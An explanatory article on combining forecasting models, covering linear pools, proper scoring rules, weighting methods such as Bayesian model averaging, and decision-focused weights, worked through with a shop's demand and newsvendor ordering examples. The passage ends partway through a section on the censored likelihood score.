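# Decision-focused model combination: weighting forecasting models by the scores and utilities that matter for a decision

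## What does it mean to combine forecasting models, and how are weights usually chosen?

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. In an early example from 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true figure. The modern literature starts with a 1969 paper by J. M. Bates and Clive Granger. In 2021, almost 14% of forecasting papers concerned combination, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022). Most of this work aims at accuracy, but a smaller and newer body of work, on decision-focused combination, chooses weights to improve the outcome of a decision, such as the return on a portfolio or the cost of running a power grid.

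A shop manager, for example, must order a product on Monday for the week ahead and has three models of demand. Model 1 forecasts demand of 100 units, model 2 forecasts 120 and model 3 forecasts 90. Each is a point forecast, a single best guess. A point forecast is a poor basis for an order because an unsold unit and a missed sale rarely cost the same. Stock-control rules therefore tend to use a quantile of demand, such as the level that demand will stay below in nine weeks out of ten, as Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand*. The manager needs a predictive distribution to find a quantile, because it gives a probability to every possible level of demand. In this example, each model supplies a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on its point forecast, and the standard deviations are 10, 10 and 30 units respectively.

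If the manager wants a good forecast, Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969, reprinted 2001) advises against keeping only the best model and dropping the other two, because a rejected forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use variables that the chosen forecast leaves out, or assume a different relationship between the same variables.

### The linear pool

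The usual way to merge predictive distributions is the linear pool, their weighted average:

$$p(y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,p_j(y),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j=1.$$

Here $y$ is the outcome (the week's sales), $p_j(y)$ is the probability density that model $j$ gives to that outcome, and $w_j$ is the model's weight. The conditions on the weights ensure that the result is a probability distribution. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, trace the method to a 1961 paper by Stone. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, repeat a 2019 assessment that most applications still focus on the method.

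A weight is the share of the combined distribution that comes from one model. Suppose the chance that sales exceed 120 units is about 2% under model 1, 50% under model 2 and 16% under model 3. The pool puts that chance at 23% with equal weights and at 19% with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A manager using the second set of weights therefore has a little less reason to stock up.

Pooling also changes the width of the forecast. If model $j$ has mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$, the pool has

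$$\mu=\sum_j w_j\mu_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_j w_j\sigma_j^2+\sum_j w_j(\mu_j-\mu)^2.$$

The second term of the variance is the disagreement between the models' means. An equally weighted pool of models 1 and 2 has a mean of 110. The first term of its variance is $0.5\times100+0.5\times100=100$, and the disagreement adds $0.5\times(100-110)^2+0.5\times(120-110)^2=100$. The pool's variance is therefore 200 and its standard deviation is 14.1 units, compared with 10 for each model.

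Whether the extra width helps depends on the models. A forecast is calibrated if events to which it gives a 90% chance happen 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Hora showed in 2004 that a non-trivial linear pool of two calibrated density forecasts is uncalibrated, a result that Gneiting and Ranjan extend. Such a pool tends to be too wide. When the individual models are overconfident, their forecasts are too narrow, and the widening helps correct them. Some forecasters avoid the widening by averaging quantiles instead of probabilities. For models 1 and 2, this gives a normal distribution with mean 110 and the original standard deviation of 10. Others, including Wu and Griffin, keep the linear pool and reshape it after choosing the weights.

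### Scoring a whole distribution

To reward models for past performance, one needs a way to compare an entire distribution with the single outcome that followed. A scoring rule does this. The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what happened:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(p,y)=\log p(y).$$

A higher log score is better. Suppose the shop sells 105 units. Model 1 gave that outcome a density of 0.0352, so its log score is −3.35. Model 2 gave it a density of 0.0130, so its log score is −4.35.

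The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with the cumulative distribution $F(z)$, the probability of an outcome no larger than $z$. It compares that curve with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the realised outcome, and adds up the squared gap over all values:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2dz.$$

A lower CRPS is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a closed form for normal forecasts. The score is $\sigma\,[\,s(2\Phi(s)-1)+2\varphi(s)-1/\sqrt{\pi}\,]$, where $s=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For model 1 and sales of 105, $s$ is 0.5 and the score is $10\times(0.191+0.704-0.564)=3.31$. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome, here items sold, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute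 error.

| Forecast, when 105 units sell | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −3.35 | 3.31 |
| Model 2 | −4.35 | 9.94 |
| Equal-weight pool of the two | −3.73 | 4.20 |

The pool does better than the average of its two members' scores on both measures. It can never do worse than that average, because the logarithm is concave and the CRPS is a squared distance.

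The two scores can give very different comparisons of models when an unlikely outcome occurs. If the shop sells 150 units, model 1 and the much wider model 3 have almost the same CRPS, 44.4 and 43.6, but their log scores are −15.7 and −6.3. This means that model 3 gave the outcome a density about 12,000 times as high. Wu and Griffin describe the CRPS as less sensitive to the tails than the log score, and advise choosing a score based on how the forecast will be used.

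(Signs vary between authors. Gneiting and Raftery put a minus sign in front of the CRPS so that higher is always better, while most recent work writes scores as quantities to minimise, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).)

Both scores are proper. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than their real belief. For a score where higher is better, and a forecaster whose belief is $q$, the condition is

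$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\,S(q,y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\,S(p,y)\quad\text{for every } p.$$

It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $p=q$. For example, a forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance and reports 70% expects a log score of $0.7\log0.7+0.3\log0.3=-0.61$. Reporting 90% would lower the expected score to −0.76. The linear score, which is the probability given to what happened, lacks this property. Under it, reporting 70% gives an expected score of $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$, while reporting 100% gives 0.70. The linear score therefore rewards exaggeration, even though it looks reasonable, and Gneiting and Raftery use it as an example of an improper rule. Weights fitted to such a score would favour overconfident models for the same reason.

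### The usual ways to set weights

We can compare the standard methods on one invented record that leaves out model 3. Models 1 and 2 each repeat the same forecast every week, centred on 100 and 120 units respectively. Over ten weeks, the shop sells 105 units six times and 115 units four times.

**Equal weights** give each model $1/J$, here 0.50, whatever its past performance, so there is nothing to estimate. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters pools its members' probability forecasts for inflation and growth this way. Researchers use equal weights as the benchmark because they have proved hard to beat.

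**Inverse squared-error weights** come from Bates and Granger, who worked with two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. If $e_{j,t}$ is the error of model $j$'s point forecast in period $t$,

$$w_j=\frac{1/\sum_t e_{j,t}^2}{\sum_{k}1/\sum_t e_{k,t}^2}.$$

In the shop's record, model 1 misses by 5 units six times and by 15 units four times, so its squared errors sum to 1,050. Model 2's sum to 1,450. Model 1 therefore gets a weight of $1450/2500=0.58$. Forecasters often compute the sums over a recent window, or discount older errors, so that the weights adjust as the models' performance changes.

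This formula treats the models' errors as uncorrelated. Bates and Granger also derived the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error when the errors are correlated, $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1/(\mathbf 1'\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf 1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of the errors' variances and covariances and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The derivation assumes unbiased forecasts. This second formula gives model 1 a weight of 0.55 when applied to the raw errors of the ten weeks, and the combined point forecast is 109, which equals the average of the shop's sales. With real data the covariances are hard to estimate, particularly when there are many models. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues review early follow-up studies which found that combinations did better when they left the correlations out.

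**Optimal log-score weights** carry the same idea over to whole distributions. Hall and Mitchell proposed in 2007 to choose the weights that would have given the pool the highest average log score in the past:

$$\hat w=\arg\max_{w}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\Big(\sum_{j}w_j\,p_{j,t}(y_t)\Big).$$

They started from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the pool is from the true distribution. It is the expected value of $\log(\text{true density})-\log(\text{pool density})$. The true density is unknown, but the weights do not affect the first term, so minimising the divergence means maximising the expected log score. They estimated the expected score by the average of past log scores. In 2011, Geweke and Amisano justified this method theoretically and gave it a Bayesian interpretation.

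In each of the six weeks with sales of 105, model 1 gave the outcome a density of 0.0352 and model 2 gave it 0.0130. In the other four weeks these figures swap. The average log score of the pool is highest, at −3.71, when model 1 has a weight of 0.72, compared with −3.75 for model 1 alone and −3.73 for equal weights. Because the logarithm is taken after summing over the models, the criterion scores the pool as a whole, so a model that is worse on average can still receive weight if it does well in the weeks when the other does badly. Some forecasters instead choose the weights that minimise the CRPS of the pool.

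**Bayesian model averaging** (BMA) starts from a different question, namely which model generated the data. Each model $M_j$ gets a prior probability, and its weight is the probability that it is the true one given the observations:

$$w_j=P(M_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_T)\;\propto\;P(M_j)\;p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid M_j).$$

The last factor is the marginal likelihood, the density that the model gave to the entire series after averaging over its unknown parameters. The chain rule of probability breaks it into one-step-ahead forecasts:

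$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid M_j)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_j(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The logarithm of this product is the sum of the model's log scores for the next observation. Apart from the prior, nothing else about a model's record enters its weight. Poor forecasts four weeks ahead, or expensive orders the shop placed because of the model's forecasts, would not directly affect it.

The product form also explains why BMA tends to put nearly all the weight on one model. With equal priors, the log of the ratio $w_1/w_2$ is the number of periods times the average difference in log score. In the shop's record, model 1's log score is higher by 1 in six weeks and lower by 1 in four, an average lead of 0.2 per week. After ten weeks the odds in its favour are $e^{2}$, or 7.4 to 1, a weight of 0.88. If the same proportions hold over a hundred weeks, the odds are $e^{20}$, about 485 million to 1.

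| Method | Weight on model 1 after 10 weeks | After 100 weeks in the same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Inverse squared error | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Optimal log score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| BMA | 0.88 | above 0.99999999 |

This is correct if one of the models is true, since more data should then identify it. But Wang, Hyndman and colleagues point out that with a large sample the best model receives nearly all the weight even when every model is wrong. Wu and Griffin note that BMA is optimal only when the set of models includes the one that generated the data. Steel (2019), in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics*, warns that BMA weights are also typically quite sensitive to prior assumptions and that a larger sample does not remove this sensitivity.

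### Weights chosen for a decision

None of these four methods uses any information about the order the manager has to place. To bring the decision in, let $a$ be the action and let the decision loss $L(a,y)$ be what action $a$ costs when the outcome is $y$. A utility $U(a,y)$ is the same thing expressed as a gain, so $L=-U$ turns one into the other. Under a predictive distribution $p$, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss:

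$$a^*(p)=\arg\min_{a}\int L(a,y)\,p(y)\,dy.$$

If the loss is the squared distance between $a$ and $y$, the best action is the mean of $p$. If the loss is the absolute distance, the best action is the median. In the newsvendor problem, where each unsold unit and each missed sale has a known cost, the best action is a quantile that depends on those two costs.

A simpler example has only two options. Each Monday the shop can book a second delivery van for £60. Without it, late deliveries cost £200 in any week with sales above 110 units. Booking costs £60 whatever the sales, while not booking has an expected cost of £200 times the probability of sales above 110. The best action is therefore to book whenever that probability is above 0.3.

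Decision-focused combination chooses the weights whose actions would have cost least. In each past period, form the pool with candidate weights $w$, find the best action under that pool, and record what the action would have cost given what happened next. Then pick the weights with the lowest average:

$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L\big(a_t^*(w),\,y_t\big),\qquad a_t^*(w)=\arg\min_{a}\int L(a,y)\sum_j w_j\,p_{j,t}(y)\,dy.$$

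For the ten weeks of sales, the probability of sales above 110 is 0.16 under model 1 and 0.84 under model 2, so the pooled probability exceeds 0.3 if model 1's weight is below about 0.79. The manager then books the van every week, at £60 a week. With a higher weight, the manager never books it, and the four busy weeks cost £800, or £80 a week on average over the ten weeks. All weights below about 0.79 tie for best under the decision-focused criterion because they lead to the same action.

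The formula contains one optimisation inside another, because each trial set of weights requires solving the manager's problem again. *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination* (Stratigakos, Pineda and Morales, 2025) uses this nested formulation for electricity trading and grid scheduling. Most existing methods for combining probabilistic forecasts, however, optimise only a statistical score, as Wang, Kang and colleagues observed in June 2026.

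General scores and decision losses are closely related. The van decision has a cost-loss ratio of $60/200=0.3$. A theorem by Schervish, discussed by Gneiting and Raftery, shows that under mild conditions a proper score for a yes-or-no event is an average of the losses from decisions of this kind with different ratios. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), counts every ratio equally. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Weights that minimise it therefore suit a decision-maker who faces all thresholds and all cost-loss ratios evenly, whereas the shop faces a threshold of 110 and a ratio of 0.3.

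## When do the best weights depend on the decision?

The best weights depend on the decision only when every available pool is wrong. If some set of weights makes the pool equal to the true distribution of the outcome, a forecaster with enough data will find that pool by optimizing any strictly proper score.

To see why, let $q$ be the true distribution of the outcome given everything the forecaster knows at the time, and let $p_w$ be the pool with weights $w$. Over a long record from a stable process, the average score of $p_w$ approaches its expected score under $q$. If the score is strictly proper, only $q$ itself achieves the best expected score. So if some weights make the pool equal to $q$, those weights are optimal for the log score, the CRPS and every other strictly proper score. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, treat this as a known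 result. If the model is correctly specified, forecasts optimised for different proper scores perform equally well in the limit, and any differences between them are sampling noise.

The argument fails under misspecification, when no pool equals $q$. Propriety still guarantees that $q$ would score at least as well as every pool, but propriety alone does not determine which pool comes closest to $q$. That depends on how the score measures each pool's shortfall relative to $q$.

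### Two wrong models

Suppose the shop sells a second product, and weekly demand for it is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, written N(100, 20²). The manager does not know this and has two models. Model A forecasts N(100, 10²), which has the right mean but half the true standard deviation. Model B forecasts N(110, 20²), which has the right standard deviation but a mean 10 units too high. No weighted mix of the two gives N(100, 20²).

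| Forecast | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −5.22 | 12.2 |
| Model B | −4.54 | 12.7 |
| True distribution | −4.41 | 11.3 |

Model A has the better CRPS and model B has the better log score. Demand of 140 is two standard deviations from the mean under the true distribution but four under model A, and the log score penalises such misses much more heavily than the CRPS. Model A gains more on the CRPS from having the right centre.

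The best weights also differ, with model A getting 0.24 under expected log score and 0.59 under expected CRPS. More data would not close this gap, because both weights are calculated from the true distribution, not a sample. If the pool also included a third model that forecast N(100, 20²), that model would get all the weight under both scores.

Martin and colleagues conclude that when a model is misspecified, the forecaster should use a score that rewards the kind of accuracy that matters for the problem. They call a forecast coherent if no forecast optimised for a different score can beat it out of sample on the score it was optimised for. Their simulations, covered in the next section, show that the benefit depends on how the model is misspecified. They also find that pooling sometimes reduces the benefit, because a pool is more flexible than a single model and so tends to be less misspecified.

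Some forecasts beat others for every purpose. In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) say that one predictive distribution dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every proper score. They cite a result by Holzmann and Eulert (2014): if two forecasters each report the true distribution given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecast dominates. For example, let the outcome be N(μ, 1), with mean μ and variance 1, where μ changes from period to period and is drawn from N(0, 1). A forecaster who observes μ and reports N(μ, 1) dominates one who never sees it and reports N(0, 2). But neither model A nor model B is the true distribution given any information, and Ehm and colleagues note that real forecasts hardly ever are. Real forecasters also tend to know different things, without one knowing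 strictly more than the other. In either case, the ranking can change with the score.

### The cost of a decision is itself a proper score

The manager cares about the cost of the order and not about the CRPS or the log score. But the cost of the best action under a forecast can serve as a score as well:

$$S_L(p,y)=L\big(a^*(p),y\big).$$

A lower value is better. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, point out that this score is always proper. The proof takes one line:

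$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\,L\big(a^*(q),y\big)=\min_a\,\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\,L(a,y)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\,L\big(a^*(p),y\big).$$

A manager who believes $q$ expects the lowest cost from the action that is best under $q$. Acting on another forecast $p$ leads to the same action or to one whose expected cost under $q$ is no lower. Almost any decision problem therefore has its own proper score, and decision-focused weighting is the same procedure as optimal log-score weighting, with that score replacing the log score.

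Each of these scores also defines a distance between a forecast $p$ and the truth $q$, which is the extra expected loss from acting on $p$ instead of $q$. For the log score, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For squared-error loss, where the best action is the mean, it is the squared gap between the two means. Under squared-error loss, model A's distance is 0, even though its standard deviation is half what it should be, and model B's is 100.

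The squared-error case also shows that a decision score is usually not strict. Grünwald and Dawid give the score as $(y-\mathbb E_p\,y)^2$, which depends only on the forecast's mean and the outcome, so all forecasts with the same mean tie. In the earlier delivery-van decision, forecasts tie whenever they put the chance of a busy week on the same side of 0.3. Such ties cause trouble when researchers use profits or costs to compare combinations, as a later section explains.

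The lack of strictness has two consequences for the choice of weights. First, if one of the pools is the true distribution, other pools may match its expected loss but cannot beat it for any decision, so a decision-maker never has a reason to move away from it. Second, a wrong pool can be perfect for one decision, because it only needs to lead to the right action, which is much easier than getting the whole distribution right.

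### The newsvendor's cost and the CRPS

In the newsvendor problem, let each unsold unit cost $c_o$ and each missed sale $c_u$, which can include lost reputation as well as lost revenue, as Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023) observes in *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*. An order of $a$ units then costs

$$L(a,y)=c_o\,(a-y)_+ + c_u\,(y-a)_+,$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. One more unit in the order wastes $c_o$ if demand falls short of it, which happens with probability $F(a)$, and saves $c_u$ otherwise. The manager should keep adding units until the two balance:

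$$c_o\,F(a)=c_u\,\big(1-F(a)\big)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(a^*)=\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}=\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the critical ratio. If an unsold unit costs 1 and a missed sale costs 19, the critical ratio is $19/20=0.95$, and the best order is the 95% quantile of demand.

Dividing the cost by $c_o+c_u$ gives the quantile loss, or pinball loss, which statisticians use to estimate quantiles:

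$$\rho_\alpha(a,y)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(a-y), & y<a,\\ \alpha\,(y-a), & y\ge a.\end{cases}$$

The manager's cost and the pinball loss differ only by a constant factor, so the same weights minimise both.

Ehm and colleagues break this loss down further. The order can be treated as a series of separate choices about whether to stock the 101st unit, the 102nd, and so on. Stocking a unit that demand does not reach costs $1-\alpha$, and leaving out a unit that demand does reach costs $\alpha$. The other two cases cost nothing. Adding these costs over all units gives $\rho_\alpha$. Each choice is a yes-or-no decision like booking the van, with demand exceeding some threshold as the event and $1-\alpha$ as the cost-loss ratio.

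This gives a second way to read the CRPS. As a sum of Brier scores, it is twice the average loss over cost-loss ratios, added up over thresholds. Adding over thresholds first, at a fixed ratio, produces a pinball loss, which one then averages over ratios:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\alpha\big(F^{-1}(\alpha),\,y\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The CRPS is thus twice the average cost to a group of newsvendors whose critical ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with each newsvendor's two unit costs scaled to sum to one. The weights that minimize the group's average cost may not suit a newsvendor whose critical ratio is near 0 or 1, such as a shop with a ratio of 0.95.

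Model B has the right spread, so the order based on it is 10 units too high at every critical ratio. The order based on model A is exactly right at 0.5 and gets worse towards both ends, where it is 16 units too low at 0.95 and 23 units too low at 0.99. Model A leads to the cheaper order for critical ratios between about 0.16 and 0.81, and model B does outside that range. Model A has the better CRPS because it is better for about two thirds of the crowd.

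### What the wrong weights cost

At a critical ratio of 0.95, the relevant quantile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. The manager would order 116.4 units under model A, 142.9 under model B and 132.9 under the true distribution. With true demand N(100, 20²) and $k=(a-100)/20$, the expected cost of ordering $a$ units is

$$c_o\,(a-100)+(c_o+c_u)\times 20\,\big[\varphi(k)-k\,(1-\Phi(k))\big].$$

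For model A, $k$ is 0.822 and the square bracket is 0.1155, so the cost is $16.4+20\times20\times0.1155$, or 62.7 when rounded only at the end. The same calculation gives 45.2 for model B and 41.3 for the ideal order. The table repeats the calculation for four shops, which all have a cost of 1 per unsold unit but differ in the cost of a missed sale.

| Cost of a missed sale | Critical ratio | Model A alone | Model B alone | Pool with CRPS weights | Ideal order | Best weight on A |
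|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16.0 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 16.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 30.8 | 31.0 | 28.1 | 28.0 | 0.52 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 62.7 | 45.2 | 41.3 | 41.3 | 0.61 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 144.2 | 57.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 0.71 |

Choosing a single model by the wrong score can be expensive. A manager who chooses by CRPS will use model A, which costs 39% more than using model B at a critical ratio of 0.95 and two and a half times as much at 0.99. A manager who chooses by the log score will use model B, which is better at those two ratios but costs 12% more than model A at a ratio of 0.5. Neither score is a safe guide, because neither depends on the shop's costs.

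Pooling with slightly wrong weights, on the other hand, can be cheap. The best weight at 0.95 is the one that puts the pool's 95% quantile exactly at the ideal order of 132.9. Model A gives a probability of 0.9995 to demand below that level and model B gives 0.8739, so the weight solves

$$0.9995\,w+0.8739\,(1-w)=0.95,$$

which gives 0.61. This pool is not the true distribution, yet it leads to the ideal order. The CRPS weight of 0.59 leads to an order of 133.4, half a unit too high, and the extra cost is about 0.01. In all four rows the CRPS weight costs less than 1% more than the ideal order. Equal weights cost at most 2.2% more. Even the log-score weight of 0.24, which is a long way from the best one in every row, costs only between 4% and 6% more.

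One reason is that the cost curve is flat near its lowest point. For a small error in the order, the extra cost is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,(c_o+c_u)\,q(a^*)\,(a-a^*)^2,$$

where $q(a^*)$ is the true density of demand at the ideal order. At a ratio of 0.95 this is about 0.05 times the squared error, so an order that is two units off costs an extra 0.2.

The other reason is specific to these models. At critical ratios of 0.8 and above, model A leads to an order that is too low and model B to one that is too high, so some mix of them gives exactly the right order and nearby mixes come close. Suppose model B were instead N(90, 20²), so that its centre is 10 units too low rather than too high. By symmetry, the CRPS weight on model A is still 0.59. But at a critical ratio of 0.95, both models now lead to orders that are too low, 116.4 units for A and 122.9 for B. The best pool is model B alone,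 at a cost of 48.0, while the CRPS weights lead to a cost of 56.7, or 18% more. Slightly wrong weights therefore add little cost when the models' errors fall on opposite sides of the ideal action but can add much more when they fall on the same side, and the CRPS alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

Research on accuracy also supports this. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) found that two sets of weights must differ by a surprising amount before a standard test can tell the resulting forecasts apart. In their simulations with an optimal weight of 0.25, the test detected that the optimised combination was better than equal weights less than half the time at every sample size under 1,000 observations. However, they measured squared error and log loss, and a difference that is hard to detect by those measures can still matter for an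 unusual decision. Their result also includes estimation error, which the population figures in the table exclude and a later section covers.

### When the loss changes only the safety margin

Much of the combination literature concerns point forecasts, where the decision can greatly affect the action without changing the weights. The weights of Bates and Granger minimise squared error, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that only the means, variances and covariances of the errors matter under this loss. Elliott and Timmermann (2004) studied the weights under other losses in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under General Loss Functions and Forecast Error Distributions*.

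Let $f_j$ be the point forecast of model $j$, and let the manager order a weighted average plus a constant:

$$a=w_0+\sum_j w_j f_j,\qquad \sum_j w_j=1.$$

The constant $w_0$ is a safety margin. If missed sales are expensive, the manager adds units to the combined forecast. Suppose the loss depends only on the gap between order and demand, and the individual forecasts are unbiased, so the combined error $e=y-\sum_j w_jf_j$ has mean zero.

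The best weights do not depend on the loss if changing the weights changes only the scale of the combined error's distribution. In symbols, $e=\sigma(w)Z$, where the scale $\sigma(w)$ depends on the weights and $Z$ has mean zero and a distribution that does not depend on them. This holds if the individual models' errors are jointly normal or, more generally, if they follow an elliptical distribution, whose joint density is constant along ellipses. Elliptical distributions include some heavy-tailed ones, such as the multivariate t.

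The argument then has three steps, for any convex loss:

1. Fix the margin $w_0$ and let $\sigma$ grow from zero. The expected loss is a convex function of $\sigma$, and by Jensen's inequality it is never below its value at $\sigma=0$. So it cannot fall as $\sigma$ grows.
2. Because this is true for every margin, it is also true when the manager picks the best margin for each $\sigma$. A smaller $\sigma$ is never worse.
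3. The weights that minimise $\sigma(w)$ are therefore optimal. These are Bates and Granger's weights, whatever the loss.

When forecast errors are normal, the critical ratio affects the margin the manager adds to the combined forecast and the expected cost, but not the best weights. At a ratio of 0.95, the manager adds $1.645\,\sigma$ and expects to pay about $2.06\,\sigma$.

Chan and Pauwels (2023), in *Optimal Forecast Combination with Mean Absolute Error Loss*, give the same argument for absolute error. If the combined error is normal, its expected absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the weights that minimise expected squared error also minimise expected absolute error. They argue that this equivalence extends well beyond normal errors, including to a wide class of skewed errors, as long as the weights sum to one. In their example with two mildly skewed errors, both losses give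 the first forecast a weight of 0.23. When they make the weights sum to 0.5 instead, which biases the combination, the first forecast's weight is 0.16 under absolute error and 0.11 under squared error.

However, this equivalence does not hold for every pair of error distributions. Suppose one model is exactly right three weeks out of four and misses by 2 units in the fourth, while another misses by 1 unit every week. Both are too high as often as too low, and their errors are independent. Both error variances equal 1, so minimizing squared error gives each model half the weight. That combination has a mean absolute error of 0.625, whereas the first model alone has a mean absolute error of 0.5, and minimizing absolute error gives it all the weight. The best weights differ, even though the losses and errors are symmetric, because changing the weights changes the shape of the combined error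 distribution.

Skewed errors combined with an asymmetric loss can have a much larger effect. Elliott and Timmermann show that the two together can overturn the usual finding that equal weights beat estimated optimal ones, and that the optimal weights can change significantly with the degree of each.

In a small example, one model misses surges in demand. Its forecast is 1 unit too high in nine weeks out of ten and 9 units too low in the tenth. The other model misses slumps, with a forecast that is 1 unit too low in nine weeks out of ten and 9 units too high in the tenth. Both models are unbiased with an error variance of 9, and their errors are independent, so equal weights minimize the combination's expected squared error. Now suppose an unsold unit costs 1 and a missed sale costs 19.

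| Combination | Best margin | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model that misses surges | +9 | 9 |
| Equal weights | +5 | 5 |
| Only the model that misses slumps | +1 | 1 |

With a margin of one extra unit, a shop using the model that misses slumps never runs out and has 10 units left over in one week out of ten. With the other model, the shop needs a margin of 9 units every week to cover the rare surges it misses. Among weighted averages with a margin, the best one puts all its weight on the model that misses slumps. If the two unit costs are swapped, all the weight moves to the other model, while the squared-error weights stay at one half.

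Decision-focused weights can matter for predictive distributions even when nothing is skewed. In the example with models A and B, every distribution is normal, yet the best weight ranges from 0.52 to 1.00. This is consistent with the earlier result, which concerns averages of point forecasts, where the manager can set the margin freely. In a linear pool, the weights determine the centre, spread and shape of the distribution together, and the order follows from the pool without a separate margin. The weights therefore have to correct errors in the models' spread that a free margin would absorb.

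Whether skewness matters in practice depends on the data. In *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations*, van Eijk and Ghosh (2025) combined analysts' forecasts of company revenue under several assumptions about the errors. Compared with ordinary mean regression, a version with skewed, heavy-tailed errors more often got the sign of the revenue surprise right and more often came closer to actual revenue than the equally weighted consensus did. They take this as evidence that the errors of combined revenue forecasts are skewed and heavy-tailed. The evidence is indirect, since their method targets the most likely value of revenue and neither result measures the loss from a decision. But it suggests that revenue forecasters should check the shape of the errors before assuming that squared-error weights suit every purpose.

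## Can weights be fitted to the part of the distribution that matters?

A shop with a critical ratio of 0.95 cares mostly about high demand. In the earlier example, true demand is N(100, 20²), and the log score gives a weight of 0.24 to model A, N(100, 10²), and 0.76 to model B, N(110, 20²). With these weights, the shop orders 140 units, 7 more than the ideal 133. A mild remedy is to keep a statistical score but make it emphasize the region of interest, here demand of 120 units or more. The manager can then fit the weights without stating costs or calculating orders. Banks similarly care about the lower tail of their returns, which contains the large losses.

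### Scoring only the extreme cases

Fitting the weights only to busy weeks, those with demand of at least 120, favours the model that gives surges the most probability, because the quiet weeks that would lower its score are left out. When the weights are chosen for the best log score in the busy weeks, model B gets all the weight, because it gives every demand level above 120 a higher density than model A does. But model B puts the chance of a busy week at 31%, when the true figure is 16%, and the order rises to 143 units.

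In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show how badly this can go wrong. They simulated 10,000 outcomes from a normal distribution with variance 2/3 and a mean that changed from case to case, and compared three forecasts. The perfect forecast uses the right mean and variance each time. The unconditional forecast is always N(0, 1), which is correct on average over all cases. The "extremist" forecast adds 2.5 to the right mean. Both scores in the table are average penalties, so lower is better.

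| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes | Log score penalty, all cases | Log score penalty, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecast is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. If the public judges forecasters only after disasters, always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy, which leaves forecasters with a dilemma.

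Both scores are proper, but selecting cases by their outcome destroys that property. If one multiplies a proper score by a weight $u(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer the true density $q$ but

$$p(y)=\frac{u(y)\,q(y)}{\int u(z)\,q(z)\,dz}.$$

For the shop, $u$ is 1 when demand is at least 120 and 0 otherwise. The best-scoring forecast is then the true distribution restricted to demand of at least 120 and scaled up by $1/0.159=6.3$. This forecast predicts that every week will be busy, yet its log score in each busy week is better than the true distribution's by $\log 6.3=1.84$.

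Lerch and colleagues find that the problem is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. When outcomes vary little around the mean, the perfect forecast also scores best on the extreme cases. Selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids this problem, so the manager could reasonably compare a model's forecasts with actual sales in the weeks for which it predicted high demand.

### Proper scores for a region

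Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed the censored likelihood score in 2011. Let $R$ be the region of interest and $P(R)$ the probability that a forecast gives to it. The score is

$$S_R(p,y)=\begin{cases}\log p(y), & y\in R,\\ \log\big(1-P(R)\big), & y\notin R.\end{cases}$$

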